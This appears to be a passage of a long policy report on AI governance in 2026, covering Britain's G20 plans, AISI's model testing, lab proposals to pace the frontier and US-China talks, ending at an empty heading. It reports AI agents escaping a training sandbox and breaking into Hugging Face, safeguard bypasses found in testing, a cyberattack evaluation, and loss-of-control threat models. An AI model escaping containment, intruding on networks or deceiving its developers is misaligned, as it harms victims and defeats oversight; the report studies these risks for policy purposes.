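In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the next major summit, in Paris. About 60 countries, including China, signed it. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, instead warned in Paris against excessive regulation. Days later, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI).

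By April 2026 ministers were more worried about depending on the United States. In her speech on sovereignty and middle powers, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain did not want to go it alone and defined AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience". The American shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which cut off British users without warning, strengthened her case.

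Burnham initially said less about technology than his predecessor, Keir Starmer. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that warnings from experts led him to reconsider. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would seek a single set of global AI principles and standards through the G20. Hours earlier, Trump had told the assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026).

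### The warning of 30 November

AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He read parts of it aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The directors wrote that AI may be on course to improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it, though they were far from certain. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

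The directors are worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Some press reports quote the letter as warning that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the MP Liam Byrne's transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), those words are Burnham's own comment on the passage he had just read. The passage itself calls the extent of the process highly uncertain.

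Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement.

| Principle | What Burnham proposed | Level of restraint it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene | Possibly limits on training |
| Transparency | Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | Incident alerts |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the labs | Testing before release |
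| AI for good | Developers build AI for uses such as medicine and keep it from bad actors | Limits on use |

None of these principles comes with a threshold, a penalty or an inspector, and almost any government could endorse them. The first is still demanding, because it requires that people be able to notice and correct a system's failures. If nobody has reliable evidence that they could do so with much more capable systems, it implies that developers should not build those systems yet. Burnham did not draw that conclusion, but a negotiator who wanted to limit training could start from his wording.

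According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and Britain will then try to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its presidency. Leaders would sign it in November 2027, though Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

The G20 is a reasonable place for Britain to pursue its compact. Its members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, so it covers the leading labs and much of the chip supply chain, though not Taiwan. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce anything. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. Britain might get its compact adopted the same way, but an AI agreement without the United States would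 leave out the most capable labs.

### What AISI can do

AISI is Britain's best bargaining chip. It tests whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, whether the models could escape human control, and how well their safeguards work. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

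AISI's safeguards tests show why governments value outside testers. In a report published in December 2025, AISI said its experts had found a way round the safeguards of every system they had tested. But the time they needed to get round safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A lab could publish the same figures about its own model, but readers would have less reason to trust them.

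AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had two main parts. In the first, the model had to solve hacking puzzles by exploiting a flaw to reach hidden text. It solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model had been able to do a year earlier.

The second part tested whether the model could connect many such steps into a full attack. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in three of its ten attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

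Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected company. The model also failed to complete a separate simulated attack on industrial equipment.

These results mattered beyond Britain because Anthropic had not released the model to the public, and a lab can gain attention by calling its own product dangerous. The evaluation by AISI, which had no product to sell, gave other governments independent evidence that the ability was real, without anyone having to demonstrate it on a rival's network.

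It is less clear that Britain can use this work as leverage, because Britain gives much of it away. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. On 30 November Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries, apparently without conditions. Sharing the work, like DeepMind's publication of AlphaFold, earns goodwill but leaves Britain less to bargain with.

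Other countries cannot simply copy the expertise of AISI's staff or its early access to unreleased models. But the United Kingdom could lose both, because the staff could take better-paid jobs at the labs, and the labs decide who gets early access.

### Seventeen days without access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said this was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, which *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

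The administration reportedly reversed its request on 11 October, 17 days after the first report. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days before the reversal, Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. The administration may also have found that it needed British testers because it spends so little on its own testers, but it has not publicly explained the change.

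The reversal suggests that someone in Washington or at the labs valued AISI's work. It also confirms that Britain's position was weak, because ministers could not order either company to hand over a model. The reported request did not mention Google, but the official's reason would apply equally to it, and Google DeepMind's memorandum with the British government is not legally binding.

If the labs or Washington permanently withdrew access, AISI could still test models, but only after their public release, so its warnings would reach British hospitals and banks at about the same time as attackers got the model. It would learn little about systems that labs use only internally, where recursive self-improvement would probably begin.

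AISI could also keep testing open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Without American cooperation, Britain would know more about what Chinese labs had recently published than about what American labs were preparing to release. That knowledge would be useful for defence, but a poor basis for judging when frontier models had become too dangerous.

Britain's most durable asset may be research on verification. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to work with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on methods for checking AI agreements. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists developed comparable methods for nuclear weapons, which let inspectors confirm that a container held a warhead without learning how the warhead worked. An AI agreement would need similar methods for data centres, and Britain could develop them without access to anyone's unreleased model.

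### Could Britain be an honest broker?

In September Burnham said that Britain's relations with the European Union, the United States and China, together with AISI's expertise, could make the country an "honest broker". Cavanaugh and Camilleri make a similar argument, noting that AISI is not a product of either AI superpower.

The Bletchley summit is the best evidence that Britain can help broker AI restraint between the United States and China. Britain brought officials from both countries to the summit and got both governments to sign a text on catastrophic risk. A close ally of one side can also help to negotiate arms control. Harold Macmillan spent years pressing American presidents for a ban on nuclear tests, and British negotiators took part in the 1963 Moscow talks that produced one. But Britain was then accepting a limit on its own nuclear weapons, and it has no comparable AI programme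 to give up.

Beijing has reasons to doubt British neutrality. Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit declaration, which China signed. AISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart, and an American analyst then used the results to estimate how far Chinese AI lags in hacking. The testing was legitimate safety work, but a Chinese official could fairly describe it as a British agency helping Washington measure its rival. Burnham also announced the defence partnership on the same day he asked the world for common standards.

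China would probably welcome parts of his plan. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain under human control, and the fourth principle resembles Beijing's language about AI that benefits everyone. China would be more suspicious of outside experts working inside its labs. It might also see the government's phrase "kept out of the hands of bad actors" as an excuse for more export controls.

Washington is the more immediate obstacle. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He has since agreed to the alert system with China, but he did so in direct talks with Xi, and neither leader needs Burnham to arrange such talks.

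Britain is more credible as a host for negotiations than as a judge of compliance. It could draft standards, get other countries to support them, and have a text ready for Trump and Xi to adopt if an accident made them want an agreement quickly. For inspections of Chinese data centres, Beijing would probably insist on a team that included experts from countries without a military alliance with the United States.

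### Leverage through alliances

Chatham House argues that relying on closeness to Washington alone makes less and less sense for Britain. It wants Britain to pool technology with other countries that share its needs and its worries about dependence. It recommends that Britain have enough computing capacity at home to run critical AI services, with any surplus going to start-ups, universities and a technology stack shared among middle powers. It does not think Britain should try to match American or Chinese data centres.

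The political scientist Henry Farrell told Martin that smaller countries should find alternative suppliers and look for "counter leverage", ways to push back when a larger country presses them. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to build critical technologies that others depend on. Martin gives the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The closest British equivalent is the Cambridge chip designer Arm, but the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of it, so Britain has much the same problem with it as with DeepMind.

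An alliance could give Britain leverage it lacks alone. Britain, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together threaten to slow supplies of memory, materials and chipmaking machines to any country that refused a training limit. But they all depend on the United States for defence, and none has shown much willingness to use its chip industry against Washington.

Ten other countries have set up organisations like Britain's AISI, and Britain could act together with them on testing. If all their governments made early access to a model a condition of selling it in their markets, a lab would find it much harder to refuse than if Britain asked alone. Washington might retaliate, but it would have to do so against many of its closest trading partners at once.

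This would take time that Burnham may not have. Chatham House accepts that the frontier models and most of the computing power are still in the United States. For the next year or two, a coalition of middle powers could probably improve the terms of an agreement but not bring one about.

### Parliament, the public and a ban on superintelligence

In September, more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two houses, asked Burnham to back Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without government support. American legislators have also proposed a ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

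Milder proposals have more support. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a campaign by the pressure group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

The public seems to want more AI rules than the government has offered. In January 2025, YouGov asked 2,344 British adults about such rules in a survey for ControlAI.

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Require developers to prove their systems are safe before release | 87% |
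| Ban systems that can escape their environment | 75% |
| Ban systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful | 63% |
| Ban the development of AI that is smarter than humans | 60% |

ControlAI campaigns for such limits, so its choice of questions may have raised these numbers. The survey also predates the July 2026 break-ins and the attack on the pensions department, which have probably increased concern. But respondents did not have to weigh a ban against American investment or cheaper energy bills. The results suggest that Burnham could sign a strict agreement without much public opposition, though they do not show that voters would punish him for failing to get one.

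### A country that has not settled its own law

Critics say Britain is asking other countries to adopt rules it does not have itself. At Labour's 2026 conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said superintelligence was already effectively banned in Britain. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan said this was because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

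The first reason is a shortage that new data centres could end. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the second overstates what English law prohibits. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without permission, but this is not a ban on training, and a developer can buy licences. British copyright law also does not necessarily apply to training done abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim over training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

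The Commons committee identifies ten gaps in British AI safety law. The government has no power to demand access to a model or stop its deployment, and developers have no general duty to report incidents or obtain independent checks. Burnham's second and third principles would require other countries to fill gaps that Britain has left in its own law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) adds that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain.

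The government has not ruled out legislation. In a letter to Byrne in September, Narayan (2026) wrote that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Ministers may fear that a law would annoy Washington or lead labs to withhold products from Britain. Those risks are real for a law that lets the government block releases, but much smaller for one that requires incident reporting. A British law modelled on those of California and New York would add little to what American labs must do at home, and Burnham could then recommend that the G20 adopt a rule his own country follows.

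### What London would sign

| Level of restraint | Likely British position at the end of 2026 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Propose | Burnham's second principle |
| Limits on use | Propose for criminals and terrorists; accept only narrow limits on military use | Burnham's fourth principle; the defence partnership with Washington |
| Testing before release | Propose, with a role for AISI | Burnham's third principle; Britain's strength in testing |
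| Limits on training | Accept if the United States and China agree; unlikely to propose a fixed ceiling yet | Low cost to Britain; the government's rejection of a superintelligence ban |
| A verified pause | Accept if the United States and China stop; refuse to act alone | Exposure to the risks; dependence on American technology |

Britain could accept all five levels more easily than either of the larger countries, because it would give up the least. Burnham faces a difficult choice about how much to propose. A compact limited to alerts and shared testing methods would be close to what Trump and Xi already seem willing to discuss. Both might sign it, but it would change little. A ceiling on training would address the danger that AISI described in its letter, but Washington would almost certainly reject it. The standards that AISI publishes before Miami will be the first sign of which he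 prefers, particularly if they specify when a developer should stop training a model it cannot show is under control.

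## What the labs want and how they move their governments

On 30 November 2026, the day Burnham read AISI's warning to MPs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model. He also asked for laws that would let a government stop a training run. The same day, OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Both American companies called for more restraint than Washington, which refuses limits on American training.

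### Why a lab and its government want different things

The American government wants an American lab to lead, and Anthropic wants to be that lab. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI overtook it, the country would lose very little, but Anthropic might lose many of its customers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), even the lab employees who want a slowdown accept that no company can slow down alone.

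Companies face much the same dilemma as countries, but a government can resolve it for its own labs by binding them all to the same rules. The labs can't easily make such an agreement themselves, because competitors that agree to hold back products may break competition law. A lab that would like to slow down therefore has a reason to want rules even when its government does not.

Investors mostly want speed. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market flotation ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. People who pay that price expect years of growth. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh other goals against profit, but shareholders who dislike a long pause can still sell.

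Employees can press their labs to resist government demands. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance at home or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of those two companies urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down. A government that hosts several labs can often find a more willing one, which limits how strongly any of them can resist.

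Labs also have customers abroad, so they have good reason to oppose controls on who may use a model. Chip controls affect them differently, because they reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back the labs' Chinese competitors. In September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly disagreed with calls for a slowdown (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*).

### How labs influence a government

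Some of the labs' influence is ordinary lobbying. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

Governments also depend on labs for technical facts. Amodei writes that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while most outside estimates put the lag at 3 to 8 months. He may be counting models that nobody outside the labs has seen, but an official who relied on his 12-month figure would think the United States had more time to spare than one who relied on the outside estimates.

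A lab can also propose the measure used to set a limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that came next. If the model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is 8, as if the model were guessing among eight equally likely words.

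Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, provided everyone uses the same text. But it is a poor guide to skills that a model learns later by trial and error, which include much of its ability to hack or carry out long tasks. So two models with the same perplexity could pose very different dangers.

Labs' voluntary commitments affect what their government can offer abroad. On 29 September, six AI companies joined President Trump in signing an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Washington had already suggested to Beijing that labs in both countries police themselves. Without a law on training, the American government can offer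 a foreign negotiator mainly the promises its labs have made.

Labs can also offer to bring work to a country or threaten to take it away. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In Britain the companies hardly need to make such threats, because ministers already worry about losing the companies' new jobs in London.

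### What the labs have asked for

By the autumn, more than 1,300 AI company employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter first published on 28 July. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the American government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing that research. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they do not mention China.

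The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Their involvement makes the letter weaker evidence of a staff revolt, but stronger evidence of what the two companies were willing to have said in their name.

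Amodei asked more of governments as the year went on. In June he wanted them to be able to block or reverse the release of a powerful model that independent assessors judged too dangerous. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) lists the dangers Amodei had in mind: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the July break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong together. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

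His plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping them overcome legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He says that pacing does not mean halting training.

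In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a lab wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly better model to develop future ones. A government agency could also block training when a model's abilities had outrun its safeguards. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) calls this close to a licence to train.

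| Proposal | What governments would do | What it means for China |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Washington supports work on international tools for pacing | China not mentioned |
| Amodei, September | Require evaluators in every frontier lab; help labs in democracies coordinate | Coordination as far as possible, with attention to verification |
| Amodei, November | Pass laws on the five elements, with power to stop training | Coordination on safety, with export controls kept in place |
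| OpenAI, November | No stated role | Every frontier lab should accept limits |

Altman had been more specific about governments in September, when he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. OpenAI's November proposal leaves open where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

None of these proposals offers Beijing much in return. Amodei's would give China a lower risk of catastrophe but no relief from chip controls. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants Congress to pass three chip bills: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

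The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei has the steps in the wrong order. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed because Beijing was determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

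Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model of a pause, a leader that halts with a six-month lead has about a year before the follower catches up, so the American lead might just provide the one extra year, especially if chip controls slow China further. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, longer than any plausible lead would allow. If he is right, coordination with China cannot be left as a final step that may never happen.

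### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei says the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He says no incident prompted the delay, which Anthropic may extend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

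The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep improving their methods, with help from the models they already have, and start from a better position in January.

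Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. This could matter more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model. The project estimates that keeping this wait throughout the period when AI takes over its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These are medians from very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait is generous because it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

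Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That fits the project's estimate. A delay can use up much of one company's lead over its rivals and still give the world almost no extra time, which is a good argument for rules that bind every lab. The delay may do more good by preventing theft. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the best American model, no later agreement on training could recover them.

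OpenAI had a similar experience in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost". In both cases the public learned what had happened from the company itself. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could in principle confirm the next delay. Beijing probably wouldn't accept confirmation from evaluators chosen by an American company as sufficient proof, but it would be stronger evidence than the company's own account.

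### Does Hassabis speak for Google?

Demis Hassabis has wanted international institutions for AI for some time. In 2025 he suggested a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. At Davos in January 2026 an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. According to Parekh, Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay the day it was published.

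Hassabis describes what the payoff tables call a stag hunt. If the other lab leaders also mean what they say, they mainly lack confidence in one another, and verification tools would help a lot. If some of them would race once the others had stopped, verification would need to be backed by penalties. Their public agreement doesn't show which is the case, because a lab loses nothing by promising to stop on a condition that nobody has met.

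He probably cannot commit Google even to that. He made the Davos remark as chief executive of Google DeepMind, but he no longer runs the lab or the development of Gemini. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, not Hassabis, was the Google executive at the White House meeting on the September accord. Google also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did.

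There may be an ordinary explanation for this, such as a lawyer's objection to the wording. Either way, Burnham should treat Hassabis's support as that of a respected scientist with influence inside Alphabet. He would need Pichai for a promise about Gemini's next training run. Google also has more to lose from a limit on compute than Anthropic does, because it makes its own AI chips and rents computing power to other companies.

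### What Chinese labs have promised

Chinese labs have signed promises similar to the American ones. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. On paper, Zhipu has therefore accepted a condition for stopping, but each company sets its own thresholds and nobody enforces them.

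In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a pledge drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for serious dangers, set up safety teams and be open about what their models can and cannot do. The pledge does not limit training. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro are better evidence of restraint than the pledge.

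Chinese lab leaders seem to say less in public about slowing down. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. Two months later Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He said companies should warn people about the jobs at risk, but neither he nor Wu was asking the state for limits.

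Chinese labs may be worried despite their silence. A founder in Hangzhou who published an essay calling on Beijing to restrain Chinese AI would be taking a much greater personal risk than Amodei takes in San Francisco. Chinese companies probably do most of their lobbying in private, and they don't always win, as the H200 stockpile in Hong Kong shows. An American negotiator would therefore learn more about China's likely position from its officials than from its labs.

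### Do the labs want rules that protect their lead?

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's flotation, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a signed statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause on its own if necessary.

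More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Nobel laureates, the heads of groups that campaign for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting faster AI development. People who disagree this much about policy can agree that a company's reputation is undeserved, but their signatures do little to show which rules would be self-serving.

Karpf, a critic of the industry, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the flotation. Karpf also doubts the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks listen to their supervisors when the government backs those supervisors with serious penalties.

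Part of that criticism has since lost some force. In November Amodei asked for a state agency that could stop a training run, which would give the evaluators' findings consequences. He also opposes letting federal law stop states from passing stricter rules, and letting companies that comply with the rules escape liability for harm. A company trying to protect itself would normally want both.

The waiting period is the best evidence for Anthropic's sincerity. It would apply to models that advance the frontier, so it would most hold back the lab with the best model, and Anthropic is a strong candidate to be that lab. A follower could keep using an older model in its research while the leader waited. Capability thresholds suit Anthropic better. Amodei prefers them to a cap on research compute because they reward safer models. A lab that believes it is the best at safety would expect to pass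 them first. Lifland prefers the cap.

The charge is more convincing for Chinese labs. Anthropic wants a long American lead over China, and Willison notes that it has asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but denies ever seeking a ban on open-weight models. These policies would protect the company from its cheapest competitors, but they could also make a slowdown safer by lengthening the response window. Anthropic could have both motives, and outsiders have no good way to separate them.

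The distinction hardly matters to Beijing. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". That is a sensible argument to make to an American president, but close to the worst one to make to China's. Keeping that lead would also rule out the common ceiling that China might consider.

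## What has been agreed, and what stronger agreements would ask of each country

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed on parts of the two least demanding levels of restraint, incident alerts and limits on use. The published wording for both would fit on one page. Only researchers have drafted agreements on training limits and pauses, and their drafts are far more detailed than anything the two governments have written.

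### Three meetings, two sets of notes

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials held an AI dialogue just before the Washington summit. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it the first such dialogue, but American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

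Expectations for Washington were low. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the morning of 24 September Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same. Less than two days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

The table compares their readouts (the summaries that governments publish after a meeting) and includes the 2024 meeting between Biden and Xi. For Shenzhen, the American account comes from a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

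| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November; a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November; a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |

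The American and Chinese texts from September nearly match, but in the American one the two countries have already "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese one they only agree to do so. The White House published the American text on a Friday in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese text the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages one after the other.

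The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text, published hours later, still uses "AI". The difference is harmless in a text about holding talks, but the parties to a treaty banning "super intelligence" would have to settle whether they meant chatbots or machines far beyond human ability.

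The November exchange seems to have gone ahead. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Bessent announced on 11 November that the dialogue had begun. No published result is known.

### Alerts, and the problem of silence

Under an incident channel, each government has to tell the other about its accidents, even embarrassing ones, and gets early warning of the other's. Suppose a Chinese lab's AI agents escaped from a test and started breaking into American servers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A quick call from Beijing would help the victims block the agents, and Washington would know it was an accident before anyone proposed retaliating.

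It is not known whether the new channel would carry such a call. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who value its new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

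A government breaks a promise to report incidents by staying quiet, so the other government can discover the breach only if it learns of the incident another way. In April 1986 the Soviet Union kept silent about the Chernobyl accident until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. An AI incident that reached foreign networks would also leave traces in the victims' logs, but if a model deceived its developers and never left the lab, nobody abroad would have anything to detect.

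A government can also refuse to use a channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Governments also need to hear about an incident before they can pass on the news. California's law requires labs to report to a state emergency office, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days would be much too slow if escaped agents were damaging property without endangering anyone.

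Britain is not part of the American–Chinese channel and would have to rely on Washington to pass on a Chinese warning. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed a second text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Whether Britain signed is unconfirmed. Signing would require very little of Britain, since Andy Burnham already wants incident reports and outside checks.

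The Call's alerts may depend more on the companies than on the governments. OpenAI and Anthropic will usually learn of an accident in their own labs before any minister does, and they have now promised to tell others. A French official who received a warning from them might be better informed than a Chinese official waiting for Washington to decide whether to use the bilateral channel.

### Who decides to fire

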